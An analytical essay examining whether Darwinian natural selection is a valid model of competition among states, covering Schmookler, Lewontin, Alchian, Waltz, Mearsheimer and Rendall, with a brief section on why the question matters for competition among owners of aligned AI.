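# Whether Darwinian selection is a valid model of competition among states

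## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

The selection argument in international politics is the claim that competition works on states roughly as natural selection works on organisms. States whose traits bring them power survive and spread, the others disappear, and in time the powerful kind of state sets the terms for all states. The argument starts from anarchy, which in this field means that there is no government above states. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly. Two neighbours may trade and keep their treaties for a century, but neither has a higher authority to call on if the other attacks. The best-known academic version is part of neorealism, the theory Kenneth Waltz set out in 1979. Critics answer that states are few and rarely die, that they learn deliberately, and that they can change the conditions they compete under. Whether the argument survives these objections depends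 a good deal on what "selection" means, and writers on the subject have used the word in several senses.

### The claim at its strongest

In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), the American writer Andrew Schmookler told the argument as a story. Several tribes live within reach of one another, and all of them have peace if all of them choose it. Then one tribe decides it wants conquest. It attacks a neighbour, kills the people and takes the land. It defeats a second tribe and remakes that society to serve its own ends. A third flees to a poor, remote place, and the conqueror absorbs the land it leaves. The fourth resists, but can do so only by adopting the kind of organization and weapons that made the aggressor dangerous. In all four cases, the ways of power spread. Because peace depends on every tribe choosing it, any single tribe can force the rest to look to their strength.

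Nobody has to want this outcome, or even think much about power. Schmookler compares the process to the darkening of moths in industrial Britain. Coal dust darkened the surfaces the moths rested on, predators ate the pale ones, and over generations the population turned dark. This happened without darkness becoming the moths' purpose, and a society can likewise owe its survival to its armies while most of its people care about other things. Schmookler also thinks the process is slow, and that weak societies sometimes last for centuries before a stronger neighbour attacks them. That accounts for the many weak states that exist at any time, but it also makes the claim harder to refute, because a defender can always say that selection has not yet reached a surviving weak state.

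According to the Darwinian argument, no higher authority protects states, and they differ in how hard they pursue power and how well they generate it. Those that neglect it lose wars, shrink relative to their rivals, or save themselves by copying those rivals. The winners' habits persist, so power-seeking states come to dominate, regardless of what anyone intended.

This argument leaves a gap between having power and wanting it. The fourth tribe in the parable copies the aggressor's army but need not copy its ambition, and a state may adopt conscription only to keep a neighbour out. Schmookler holds that the process eventually favours societies whose hunger for power exceeds their material need, but the parable supports the conclusion that surviving states will be strong better than it supports the conclusion that they will be greedy.

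The question matters for AI because much safety research aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its owner or operator wants. Even if that research succeeds completely and every system obeys its owner, the owners will still compete, and competition could still decide which of them last and which policies they can sustain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that states will demand AI that serves their own interests and not humanity's. It argues that states which do not put power first will probably lose influence to those that do, and that this may threaten catastrophe even if the AI is aligned. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from a similar premise, that states with no central authority above them put their own strength first, and expects automated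 labour to become a possible source of economic competitiveness. States have also had to keep some support among the citizens whose labour and taxes they need, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how AI could weaken that dependence. Obedient AI therefore leaves a large danger in place if selection among states is strong, while much more depends on the owners' decisions if it is weak.

### What natural selection requires

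In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ (variation), the different types must survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring must be correlated in fitness (inheritance). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes, he restated the last condition in 1978 so that offspring inherit traits rather than fitness itself. The later wording suits states better, because an observer can see whether a tax system has persisted but cannot see fitness.

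Darwin's example was a population of wolves, some with longer legs than others. Long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and raise more young, who also have long legs. If, to use invented figures, one wolf in ten has long legs and each long-legged wolf leaves 1.2 surviving offspring for every one that a short-legged wolf leaves, the ratio of long-legged to short-legged wolves grows by a fifth each generation. It rises from 1 to 9 at the start to about 1 to 1 after twelve generations. Without inheritance, a pup's leg length would not depend on its parents'. Long-legged wolves would still eat better and raise more young, but every generation would start again with one long-legged wolf in ten.

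Lewontin pointed out that the conditions specify little. They name no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can pass through culture as well as genes. They also don't require competition for scarce goods: two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Both points help the case for selection among states. Ministries and military academies could pass on traits as genes do, and a state could gain on its rivals by growing faster, without fighting them. Treating such growth as selection requires weighing states by size as well as counting them, as *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) does. Biologists count the organisms that carry a trait, but in a market the habits of one giant firm may matter more than those of a thousand corner shops.

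A trait can meet each of these conditions separately and still fail to spread. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, noticed that a trait's bearers may have many offspring on average, and may resemble their offspring on average, but the parents with the most offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them. For example, an empire might conquer a dozen countries and leave their institutions alone, while a small state with the same institutions as the empire keeps them for centuries but conquers nobody. Those institutions don't spread, because the state that expands isn't the one that passes them on. Schmookler himself observed that conquest among modern societies, such as the Soviet domination of Eastern Europe, had changed the conquered culture only to a limited degree. He expected real transformation mainly where the victor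 had won because its culture was much better at generating power.

The logic of selection applies to populations and species as readily as to individuals, and by 1970 biologists had produced a great deal of theory about selection at those higher levels. Lewontin warned that year that direct evidence for it was then almost completely absent, and he found it remarkable that so many colleagues accepted the idea anyway. Writers on states seldom repeat this warning, but it applies to states too, because showing that states could undergo selection does not establish that they have done so to any great extent.

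### Four ways for states to become alike

Suppose that five of twenty states levy a permanent tax on land, and a century later every surviving state levies one. At least four different histories could have produced this convergence.

In one history, the fifteen states without the tax could pay for fewer soldiers, and their neighbours took their territory. This is selection, because the mix of states changed when some of them disappeared, without any government changing its tax policy.

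In another possible history, the same fifteen states disappear for reasons unrelated to tax. A dynasty dies out and its lands pass to a cousin, a harbour silts up, an epidemic empties a capital. Biologists call this sort of change drift, and it is strongest in small populations, where a few accidents can shift the totals. The list of survivors is the same as it would be under selection. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article makes the general point that reporting different rates of reproduction among variants leaves open whether the variation caused the difference, and whether a similar outcome would follow if the process were run again. Historians cannot rerun the process, so they can only ask whether, across many cases, states with the trait did better than similar states without it.

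Biologists commonly define fitness as a propensity to survive and reproduce, not as a record of success. Rendall gives the example of a predator that happens to catch the faster of two gazelles. The faster gazelle was still the fitter one. If fitness meant actual survival, "the fittest states survive" would be true by definition. Defining fitness as a propensity means the claim could be false, provided that somebody can specify which traits ought to help before looking at which states survived.

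In a third history, the states learn. All twenty survive the century, but each of the fifteen runs into debt, tries one remedy after another, and finds for itself that a land tax pays. Or their officials may study a neighbour's treasury and copy its methods. In both cases the states themselves change, and none has to fail.

Copying is hard to classify because it can also serve as the inheritance in a process of selection. If governments copy whichever state has been winning, and that state wins because of its land tax, then the tax spreads through its own effects and Lewontin's conditions are met. If officials instead compare tax systems on their merits and pick the best, or follow a fashion, their judgement determines which tax spreads. Governments have probably done all three, sometimes in the same reform. Rendall finds a similar mixture in the economic theories that influenced Waltz, where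 some firms prosper because they already suit their market, while others come to suit it by imitating a successful competitor or by trial and error.

The distinction matters because "whatever anyone intended" is true of selection and drift but not of learning or copying, which work through the intentions of governments. Governments can therefore redirect them. A state that has learned to arm, for example, can learn to negotiate. A defender of the claim can reply that states copy under threat, and that a government that refuses to copy will sooner or later lose its state. That is a good reply where the threat is real, but it makes the argument depend on how often states that refused have failed to survive.

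Tanner Greer, who writes on history and strategy at The Scholar's Stage, applies this kind of distinction to an old question about war and the state. He says most scholars of state formation believe that war makes governments stronger because a ruler under attack builds offices to raise money and men. Greer agrees that war and strong government are connected, but thinks that war "does not cause stronger government. It selects for it." Similarly, white Arctic hares survive better in snow until the whole population is white, but the snow doesn't turn any individual hare white. He bases the argument on three periods of prolonged warfare, in ancient China, Japan and early modern Europe. Against the usual view, he observes that rulers often carried out their great administrative reforms in peacetime, for economic or legal reasons unconnected with any enemy, and that some modern states have suffered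 terrible wars and stayed weak.

If war caused reform directly, reform should follow war within the same state. If war selected for reform, a state might reform for any reason, and war's effect would appear later, in which states survived. Greer's observations count against a simple version of the first view. They fit the second, but they would also fit a world in which states reformed in peacetime, their neighbours copied the reforms, and war did little to determine which states survived. A list of states that perished because they failed to reform would distinguish these two explanations. One of Greer's readers asked him for such states, and could name only Poland-Lithuania as a clear European example. Greer referred him to histories of vanished kingdoms and of city leagues such as the Hansa, which lost out to the sovereign state. Such cases are the right kind of evidence, but someone would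 have to count them to know how many there are.

### Three uses of Darwin

Some scholars apply Darwin to international politics through human nature. Thayer (2000) argues in *Bringing in Darwin* that egoism and the desire to dominate are products of human evolution, and that this gives realism a scientific foundation in place of theology or Waltz's anarchy. Johnson and Thayer (2016), in *Evolution of offensive realism*, liken chimpanzees' attacks on neighbouring groups to the behaviour that offensive realism predicts of states. Offensive realism is the branch of neorealism in which states seek as much power as they can get. In an exchange of letters, *Start the Evolution without Us* (2001), Duncan Bell and Paul MacDonald objected to Thayer's argument on the grounds that evolutionary theory offers no widely accepted explanation of human behaviour and that sociobiology is scientifically and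 ethically contested and methodologically flawed (passage reproduced on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva).

That dispute is about selection among our ancestors rather than among states, so it is not the subject of this report. The two ideas also don't support each other very well. If evolution had given every government much the same desire for power, states would differ little in that trait, and competition among them would have little to select.

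A second use is analogy. Someone who says that weak states "go extinct" may only be using a vivid phrase, which leaves little to test. Rendall's argument is more demanding. He calls it "strictly analogical" to rule out genes, but he still requires states to have reasonably stable traits, defines fitness carefully, and counts copying a trait as a way of reproducing it. An analogy this detailed depends on the Darwinian explanation as well as the vocabulary, and that explanation holds only if its conditions are met.

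In the third use, states literally form an evolving population. Lewontin's conditions apply to any entities that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so if states do these things, they evolve by natural selection in the same sense as wolves. Greer comes close to this claim when he attributes the changes in his three regions to a Darwinian process. It is the easiest of the three claims to attack, because its defenders must say what the population consists of. Another of Greer's readers raised the Holy Roman Empire, whose 300 or so princes and cities governed themselves but also paid taxes to the emperor and sent delegates to a common diet. Greer conceded that a Darwinian framework needs a better definition of "political unit". When a prince absorbed a neighboring town, a historian could count either the death of a state or a reorganization within a larger one, and the death rate of states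 depends on that choice.

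## How neorealists derive power-seeking from selection

### Firms that survive without calculating

The selection argument came to international politics from economics. In the second quarter of the twentieth century, evidence accumulated against the standard theory of the firm, which assumed that managers choose whatever brings the greatest profit. Real managers disagreed with one another, wanted things besides profit, and often lacked the information to find the best choice. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, proposed keeping most of the economist's tools but dropping the assumption that managers calculate the most profitable choice.

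Alchian began by arguing that "maximize profits" gives a manager no guidance when the future is uncertain. One investment may have a higher average return than another but a wider spread of possible results, and neither is "the maximum". Yet firms that actually make profits survive and those that lose money disappear, whatever their managers intended. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has filling stations. An economist who knows which road has fuel can predict which travellers will keep going, even though the travellers themselves don't know. If the filling stations were on a different road, the traffic that kept going would be there instead, even if every driver chose the same road as before.

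Stephen Enke made the same point in 1951 using the example of houseflies, in a passage Rendall quotes. He argued that nobody credits the flies inside a warm house on a cold night with special intelligence, since equally intelligent flies are dying outside. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that firms might act from habit or by chance, but that only those whose conduct happened to maximize profit would survive market competition.

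The three economists disagreed about how well a firm must perform to survive. Friedman's survivors behave as if they maximized. Enke's took a satisfactory course, though not necessarily the best one. Alchian's need only make some profit, which they do by being better than their actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. Later readers have often attributed a stronger conclusion to Alchian. Econlib's *Armen A. Alchian* says he argued that the survivors will be firms that came close to maximizing, and *One analogy can hide another* (2009) reports that mainstream economists cherish his article as a defence of maximization, while evolutionary economists claim it for themselves. Alchian did think that survival may push firms as a group towards the best arrangement, but he warned that an economist who expects them to converge on it "may be pushing his luck too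 far". Anyone who applies the argument to states has to choose a version, because predicting that surviving states will be better than their neighbours is very different from predicting that they will be as powerful as possible.

In Alchian's model, firms also copy whatever successful firms have in common, and an imperfect copy sometimes turns out to be an improvement. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection.

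### Waltz's argument step by step

Waltz cited none of these three economists in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), but Rendall argues from the close resemblance between their ideas and his that they influenced him. Waltz compares states with firms, distinguishes competition from imitation much as Alchian does, and insists like Alchian that his theory cannot predict what any single actor will do. He also wrote in similar circumstances, since by the 1970s many scholars doubted that governments were rational or even unified.

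The reasoning comes to something like this:

1. No government stands above states, so each must provide for its own security.
2. Every state wants at least to survive.
3. States still behave differently, and some of them behave foolishly.
4. Those that attend to their own strength and position tend to keep their place or rise. The others lose ground, and a few disappear. Waltz calls this competition.
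5. States copy the practices of those that do well. Waltz calls this socialization.
6. Policies that attend to strength and position therefore become the usual ones, whether or not governments understand why they work.

Rendall summarizes the favoured policies as putting expedience before ideology, limiting dependence on other states, and refusing cooperation that would benefit a partner more.

If governments want to survive and understand their position, they will arm out of fear, whether or not selection acts on them. Waltz often argues this way. A state arms to defend itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. Because of this "security dilemma", Waltz explains in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, states that want only safety can be as hostile to one another as states that lust for power. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) he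 adds that no state can be sure today's friend won't be tomorrow's enemy. Both arguments rely on what governments fear, whereas selection was supposed to explain the same conduct without relying on what they think.

The MIT course notes *Notes on Waltz* separate these two explanations and find a gap in both parts of the selection explanation, competition and socialization. Competition can hardly have removed imprudent states if states very rarely cease to exist. (Waltz has a reply about rise and decline, which belongs with the evidence on state death.) Socialization would make states alike only if copying were necessary for survival or if leaders had another motive to copy. A desire to survive could be that motive, but then the explanation again depends on what leaders want.

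### Why the theory does not predict one state's policy

Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells an interviewer he won't change the size of his workforce. Alchian points out that all of them can be telling the truth and the economist's prediction that firms will use less labour can still come true. Firms that happen to use less labour for each machine now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and a few years later the average firm uses less labour. The prediction is about the mix of firms, and in a later exchange, which Rendall quotes, Alchian said that reading it as a theory of individual behaviour "is fatal".

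Waltz says much the same of states. He thinks a theory of international politics does not need a theory of foreign policy, just as a theory of markets does not need a theory of the firm. Neorealism explains why wars recur, and leaves particular wars to historians who know the people and quarrels involved. For instance, the islanders of Melos defied Athens against overwhelming odds during the Peloponnesian War. Rendall notes that their defiance is a problem for a theory in which states calculate rationally. Waltz's theory can accommodate it, because he expects only that imprudent states will suffer, as the Melians did.

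The comparison with markets is weak here because the population of states is small. Alchian's economist can ignore individual drivers because there are thousands of them and some will have taken the right road. Waltz's theory is mainly about great powers, and there may be only five of them, or two. If one of the five has a reckless government, that state's policy is very nearly the same thing as the overall pattern.

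### Mearsheimer's calculating states

John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, builds his theory on the assumption that states are rational, which Waltz declined to make. Mearsheimer's states study their surroundings, estimate how others will respond, weigh benefits against drawbacks, and look beyond the immediate result. They still make mistakes because rivals conceal their strength and intentions, but they seldom act foolishly given the information they have. In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), Mearsheimer describes what he thinks Waltz lost by refusing this assumption.

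Part of the loss is scope, because a theory in which states often act foolishly cannot explain what they do. It needs a companion theory of domestic politics, which will not be a realist one. Waltz could accept this and answer that his theory still explains outcomes, such as the coalitions that form against states that grow too powerful. Mearsheimer replies that great powers produce those outcomes. If they often misread their situation, some of them will fail to join the coalition, or join late, or side with the aggressor. He notes that no effective coalition stopped Prussia between 1862 and 1870, when Bismarck won three wars and changed the European balance of power, or Germany in the 1930s. A coalition did eventually defeat Hitler, but Mearsheimer thinks it came close to failing in the autumn of 1941, when the Soviet Union nearly collapsed.

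His remaining objection concerns power-seeking. If any strong neighbour may turn out to be reckless, and allies may fail to appear, then a sensible state should want a wide margin of strength and may even have reason to start a preventive war. Mearsheimer suggests that one of the threatened powers would have done better to attack Germany in 1936 than to wait. Waltz's assumption that folly is widespread therefore leads to a harsher world than he describes. This is a good argument, but it derives power-seeking from prudence rather than from selection, and it works best where selection is weak, because there would be fewer reckless states to fear if competition removed them promptly.

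By assuming that states calculate rationally, Mearsheimer can explain both foreign policy and its results with one theory, and that theory can be tested against particular cases, which is a virtue. But he then has to explain away foolish policies. According to Rendall, he treats even Hitler's and Japan's attempts to conquer their regions as gambles that made sense beforehand, because a state that dominates its region is very safe. Rendall calls this preposterous in Hitler's case. When Mearsheimer complains that the United States has become "addicted to war", he has to explain this by American beliefs that his theory gave no reason to expect. The theory also doesn't explain why states should be rational, given that a ruler's interests often differ from the country's. Selection offered at least the beginning of an explanation, since irrational states would tend to fail.

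### Security, power or influence

So far "doing well" has been vague. Realists have given at least three accounts of what competition favours, and the selection argument has a different conclusion under each.

For Waltz, states seek security, and power is a means to it. A state can have too little power or too much, since weakness may invite attack and excessive strength leads other states to arm and combine against it. Waltz concludes that sensible statesmen seek "an appropriate amount" of power. Thus Waltz, who is most often credited with the selection argument, did not conclude that selection produces states that seek as much power as they can get.

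Mearsheimer comes closer to deriving power-seeking from selection. Offensive realists hold that expansion often makes a state safer, so a rational state keeps looking for chances to gain on its rivals. He does not present this as a result of selection, but one can recast it that way. States that seized such chances would have outlasted states that stopped at "enough", so the survivors would be power-seeking. Expansionists should then have lasted longer, but the historical record is mixed at best. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all tried to dominate their regions and were defeated. Mearsheimer also cites three successes collected by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera: Rome, the Ch'in dynasty in ancient China, and the United States in the western hemisphere.

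Rendall drops the link with survival and instead defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. He observes that Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive, so survival is evidently easy and many different policies allow it, but becoming and remaining a great power is hard. Since great powers shape international politics for other states, he thinks a theory of international politics should explain which traits lead to that position. Influence differs from power because a state may leave its power unused, as the United States largely did between the world wars, or may change the world in ways it never intended. The definition also covers how states pass on their traits. Rendall thinks imitators matter more than colonies here, because the United States is the only indisputable case of a colony that became a great power.

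Rendall's main illustration compares Sweden with Prussia. Sweden dropped out of great-power competition after the seventeenth century and had three fairly tranquil centuries. Prussia kept competing, became Germany, twice tried to dominate Europe and was partitioned. A state that wanted security should have copied Sweden, but Prussia shaped European politics, and by Rendall's definition Imperial Germany was the fitter state. He quotes the younger Moltke, chief of the German general staff, who complained during the Moroccan crisis of 1911 that without a firmer stand Germans would be left to make money in peace and "develop into ninnies". Rendall thinks states whose leaders hold such convictions, whether or not they are calculating influence, are more likely to reach the top, which explains why reckless conduct is so common there.

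Rendall compares great powers to the people at the high-stakes tables in Monte Carlo. An observer can predict that they bet large sums without knowing their motives, because nobody who refuses to do so gets a seat. The comparison explains why great powers are gamblers, but it does not show that gambling increases a state's influence on average. Suppose a hundred cautious states have one unit of influence each. Another hundred gamble, and ten of them become great powers with five units each while the other ninety are left with none. Every great power is then a gambler, yet the average gambler has half a unit, so the cautious states are fitter by Rendall's own definition. If each winner has twenty units instead, the average gambler has two, and the gamblers are fitter. Rendall could reasonably say that the second set of figures is nearer the truth, since he believes that a few states like Russia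 do more to shape international relations than all others combined. But he would have to count the gamblers who lost, and comparing one state that withdrew with one that rose does not provide that count. Alchian had seen the same problem in markets, where greater uncertainty makes profits more likely to go to the venturesome and lucky.

### Is the influence account circular?

If fitness means influence, "the fittest states have the most influence" seems true by definition. Rendall gives the answer already given for survival, that fitness is a propensity, in this case expected influence. He adds that a state's fitness always depends on other properties. Some are material, such as coal, some are institutional, such as the means of raising troops, and others concern what the state wants. He thinks this last group matters most for risk-taking. Anyone who calls one state fitter than another can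 therefore be asked which properties make it fitter, and their answer can be wrong.

A related objection is that influence exists only between particular states, so no state is fitter overall. Rendall replies that in baseball, team A may usually beat team B, B may usually beat C, and C may usually beat A, yet one team can still have the best chance of winning the most games over a season.

These replies answer the charge that the claim is true by definition, but not the more practical worry that a historian can nearly always find a trait to explain a success once it has happened. Rendall accepts that scholars often identify the relevant traits by reasoning backwards from results. He also allows that a trait can raise fitness in the short run and lower it in the long run. Extreme nationalism, he says, increased German and Japanese influence in the 1930s and then led both countries to encirclement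 and defeat. That is a plausible reading of the 1930s, but if scholars can choose any period, they can count almost any trait as fit. A fair test therefore has to fix both the trait and the period in advance.

### From faring better to maximizing power

Even if competition favours some states over others, and the favoured states have more power, concluding that states maximize power requires several further premises.

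Selection pressure would have to be severe to leave only the best-adapted states. A state whose rivals are all mediocre can survive without being the best possible competitor, just as a firm that beats its neighbours stays in business even if a perfect firm would have ruined it. The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952, as Rendall reports, that nothing guarantees a constant surplus of new firms over those that can survive, so there is no reason to expect that only the best-adapted remain. A surplus of new states is no more certain. Competition can also select only among policies that governments have tried. Alchian compares a firm that improves by trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can climb to the top of its own rock, but to reach the top of the mound it may first have to go down. Likewise, a state that has improved its army in small steps for a century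 may still be much weaker than it could be.

The argument also leaves a gap, as Schmookler's parable does, between having power and wanting it. Selection for strong states becomes selection for ambitious ones only if ambition made them strong. Rendall supplies that premise when he says that the will to expand matters more than resources for risk-taking. His example is the United States, which had the wealth and institutions of a great power by the end of the nineteenth century but did not fully behave like one until the 1940s, when it acquired an ideology to match. The example supports him, but the United States also grew very powerful for half a century without that ideology.

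Even if ambition does make states strong, selection would favour maximizing power only if more ambition always brought more power. Coalitions are the main reason to doubt that it does. A state that expands may gain territory, or may frighten its neighbours into combining against it. Let *p* be the chance that it wins, *G* what it gains if it does, and *L* what it loses if a coalition defeats it. Expansion brings a net gain on average only if *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). A state that could add a third to its strength by winning, and would lose everything by failing, needs better than a three-in-four chance. As the state grows, it has more to lose and its neighbours have more reason to unite, so it needs a better chance of winning just as its chances are getting worse. Past some point, restraint is the better choice. Selection would then favour states that expand while their victims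 are isolated and stop before the others combine, as Bismarck did when he fought three limited wars and spent the following years preserving the balance he had changed. Such states would not be maximizing power, although they might appear to be while they were expanding.

How much a state gains from restraint depends on how reliably others form coalitions against expansion. Where coalitions fail, as they did against Rome and the Ch'in, the state that keeps expanding conquers the rest, and the argument for maximizing power becomes much stronger. The best policy for one state thus depends on what the others are like. An expansionist state does badly among alert neighbours but may do very well among distracted or divided ones, so competition need not favour one kind of state everywhere.

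Rendall's theory makes it puzzling that coalitions form against aggressors. If great powers behave as though they sought influence, joining a successful aggressor for a share of the gains should often be worthwhile, yet states more often oppose one. Rendall attributes this to domestic politics, in which leaders must satisfy supporters who would rather keep what they have. If he is right, the main check on power-seeking among states comes from political competition within them, which Waltz's theory leaves out.

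## Whether states vary, inherit and reproduce

### What the population consists of

Lewontin's conditions apply to the members of a population, so anyone who claims that states evolve must first say what the members are. They could be states, regimes, institutions, or single practices such as conscription. The choice affects even simple facts, such as how many members have died.

The number of states that are born or die depends on which political units count as states. In 1800 the Holy Roman Empire had about 300 self-governing principalities and cities. By 1815, Napoleon's wars and the settlements that followed had left about forty German states. About 260 states died in those fifteen years if each principality or city counts as a state, but only one died, in 1806, if the Empire does. Births depend on the same choice. A prince who divided his lands among his heirs created new states if principalities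 count. If only the Empire counts, he just changed its internal divisions, since moving its outer border took a war and a formal treaty.

Counting regimes gives different numbers again. Russia lost its regime in 1917 but kept most of its territory. A practice can outlast both the regime and the state that introduced it. The French brought their civil code to the Rhineland, and courts there used it until 1900, long after Prussia took over the region.

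Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, distinguishes the unit of selection from the arena of selection. The unit is the kind of thing that carries the trait and does well or badly, and the arena is the set of units being compared. Biologists usually take the organism as the unit and its population as the arena. A historian of Europe who takes the state as the unit must still decide whether the arena includes every German principality or only the great powers.

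One school of social scientists, the defenders of "generalized Darwinism", deals with the problem by using two units at once. They hold that variation, selection and inheritance operate among social institutions as literally as among organisms, although the mechanisms differ. They take the distinction between interactors and replicators from the philosopher David Hull. Hodgson's *Social Evolution is Lamarckian* defines an interactor as a fairly cohesive entity that deals with its environment and carries replicators inside it. A replicator is the information that gets copied. In biology these are roughly the organism and its genes. For states, the interactor would be the state, which wins or loses wars, and the replicators would be its laws and administrative routines, which other states can adopt.

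This division is sensible, and it explains how a law code can flourish while the state that wrote it declines. It doesn't settle where one state ends and the next begins, because "cohesive" is a matter of degree. The Empire's members defended it jointly but ran their own courts and treasuries. Members of the school also disagree about what the interactors and replicators are. *In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008) reports that three of its six authors treat business firms as interactors and habits and routines as replicators, while other Darwinian theorists prefer individuals or groups as interactors and ideas as replicators.

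### Variation

States obviously differ, but neorealists expect them to become more alike, and selection needs differences to work on. In 1970 George Price published a general equation for evolutionary change. Gardner explains that, in Price's mathematics, the effect of selection on a trait's average value equals the trait's variance (how widely its values spread) multiplied by the slope of the line that best relates fitness to the trait. If the variance among states halves and the slope stays the same, selection on the trait becomes half as strong. If all great powers had the same armies and ambitions, they could fight as often as ever, and some would still rise while others fell, but competition would no longer select for armies or ambition.

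In animal populations, mutation and the reshuffling of genes replace lost variety. Hodgson and Knudsen (2011), in *Underqualified*, distinguish two kinds of selection by whether new variety appears. Subset selection adds none. When a fox gets into a henhouse, for example, the surviving chickens may be faster on average than the original flock, but they include no new kind of chicken. Successor selection involves offspring or copies that differ a little from the originals, so the next round of selection has new variety to act on. Hodgson and Knudsen define Darwinian evolution as repeated rounds of successor selection.

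Waltz's theory explains well how competition eliminates states, but it explains very little about where new kinds of state come from. People with political programmes created new kinds of state in revolutionary France in 1793 and Bolshevik Russia in 1917. A realist might answer that competition was harsher in earlier centuries and has already removed the states that neglected power. Rendall, drawing on the political scientist Iain Wilson, notes that this does not explain what would remove a state that later went back to neglecting power.

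States rarely converge completely, however, and they converge faster in some traits than in others. Governments that buy similar weapons and keep similar accounts may still want very different things from their neighbours. Variation is probably the easiest condition for states to meet, as long as the claim of selection is about a trait in which they still differ.

### Inheritance

Rendall suggests that the "genes" that keep a state's traits stable are enduring material resources, strategic culture (beliefs and preferences about international relations) and the institutions that embody this culture. Institutions can preserve beliefs because officials train their successors and leave files behind, laws bind until repealed, and ruling parties promote people who share their view of the world. Rendall includes the selection of leaders among the procedures that give a state's conduct continuity.

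Material resources fit this scheme badly. A coalfield helps the state that owns it until the coal runs out, but other states can't copy it. Its persistence within one state is enough for subset selection, for which Hodgson and Knudsen require only "enduring identity", but it isn't inheritance between states.

Strategic culture can pass from one generation of officials to the next, but it can also change abruptly. Within a few years of 1945, West Germany and Japan gave up the expansionist beliefs that had governed German and Japanese policy in the 1930s. The effects of selection for an ideology can accumulate only while the ideology lasts, so a defeat that changes a country's aims stops the process there even though the country survives.

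Inheritance between states raises a further problem. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, points out that inheritance requires influence to run in one direction, from ancestors to descendants, and that we must be able to tell who influenced whom. He imagines two researchers who send a theory back and forth, each revising it in response to the other. Both influence the result, but neither inherits it. The same is true of the members of a customs union who adjust their rules to one another for decades. Nettle also quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that if there are too many parents there are no parents at all. This applies to a government that studies twenty constitutions before drafting its own.

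Nettle allows that some cultural traits behave as though inherited, such as the sounds of a native language, which children acquire early and mostly keep. The closest parallel among states may be the legal system that a colony receives from its ruler and keeps after independence. The ruler is clearly the parent, and most of the influence goes from ruler to colony.

Some copying isn't inheritance. Aldrich and colleagues give the example of laughter spreading through a room, where a signal triggers something everyone could already do. They count copying as replication only if the recipient gains a new capacity that it can pass on in turn. By that standard, a government that cuts a tariff because its neighbours did has inherited nothing, since it could already cut tariffs, but one that founds a central bank and trains staff who later advise other countries has gained a capacity and passed it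 on.

### "Babies" and "students"

Rendall borrows from the philosophers Elliott Sober and Jean Gayon the idea that social organisms, such as firms and states, can reproduce in two ways. They can have "babies", as when a firm creates a subsidiary or a state founds a colony, or "students", when others copy their traits.

Secession also produces new states, but it is unclear whether they count as offspring of the old one. A seceding country usually keeps much of the old state's law and language while rejecting whatever caused the split. The American colonists kept English common law but rejected the monarchy, so whether independence reproduced the British state depends on which trait is considered.

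Growth could also count as reproduction if states are weighted by size as well as counted. In Gardner's version of the mathematics, a member's fitness is its later share of the population divided by its earlier share. A state that doubles its share of world influence has a fitness of 2, even if it has founded no colony and nobody has copied it. This definition suits the study of great powers, but it is far from reproduction in the ordinary sense, because there is no parent or offspring, only the same state at two dates.

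Rendall puts most weight on students, and his best example is Germany. Nationalism helped Napoleonic France to conquer half of Europe. Germany copied it, and a unified, nationalistic Germany then eclipsed France. Rendall concludes that nationalism both increased and decreased French influence. He compares it to altruism in the face of danger, which lowers an animal's own chance of survival but raises the chance that the trait will survive in its offspring.

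The comparison works if nationalism is what evolves, because nationalism spread. It fails if the French state is what evolves, because Germany, which learned the most from France, nearly ruined it. Rendall defines fitness as expected influence, so France's effect on Germany counts towards French fitness. That definition may be right for explaining European history, but France's influence on Germany did not protect France from defeat in 1871. The same events can therefore count as success in a theory about which ideas spread and as failure in a theory about which states prosper, and the selection argument often shifts from one theory to the other without acknowledgment.

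### Too few generations, copied too badly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, made a more general objection in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was replying to a claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. He thought the useful question was how much pressure there would be, and that corporations face very little.

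Yudkowsky's argument depends on how accurately traits are copied. A cell copies its DNA with about one error in a hundred million letters per generation, so a useful gene can last for millions of generations. A gene that gives its bearers a 3 percent advantage may take 768 generations to spread, and only then can a second gene that depends on it become common. Complex organs arise by many such steps. Much of a corporation's character comes from its chief officers, who cannot be copied when the company creates an offshoot. If a company's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations before its effects are lost. Yudkowsky estimated that even with perfect copying, corporations would have had at most ten generations.

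He accepts that incompetent companies go bankrupt, so that the survivors are more competent than the average company ever founded. But he compares this to the way we are more likely to see a star that burns for a long time than one that explodes soon after forming, even though new stars don't inherit the traits of long-lived ones. People design the complicated parts of a corporation, and bankruptcy provides only a little yes-or-no information about whether their designs work.

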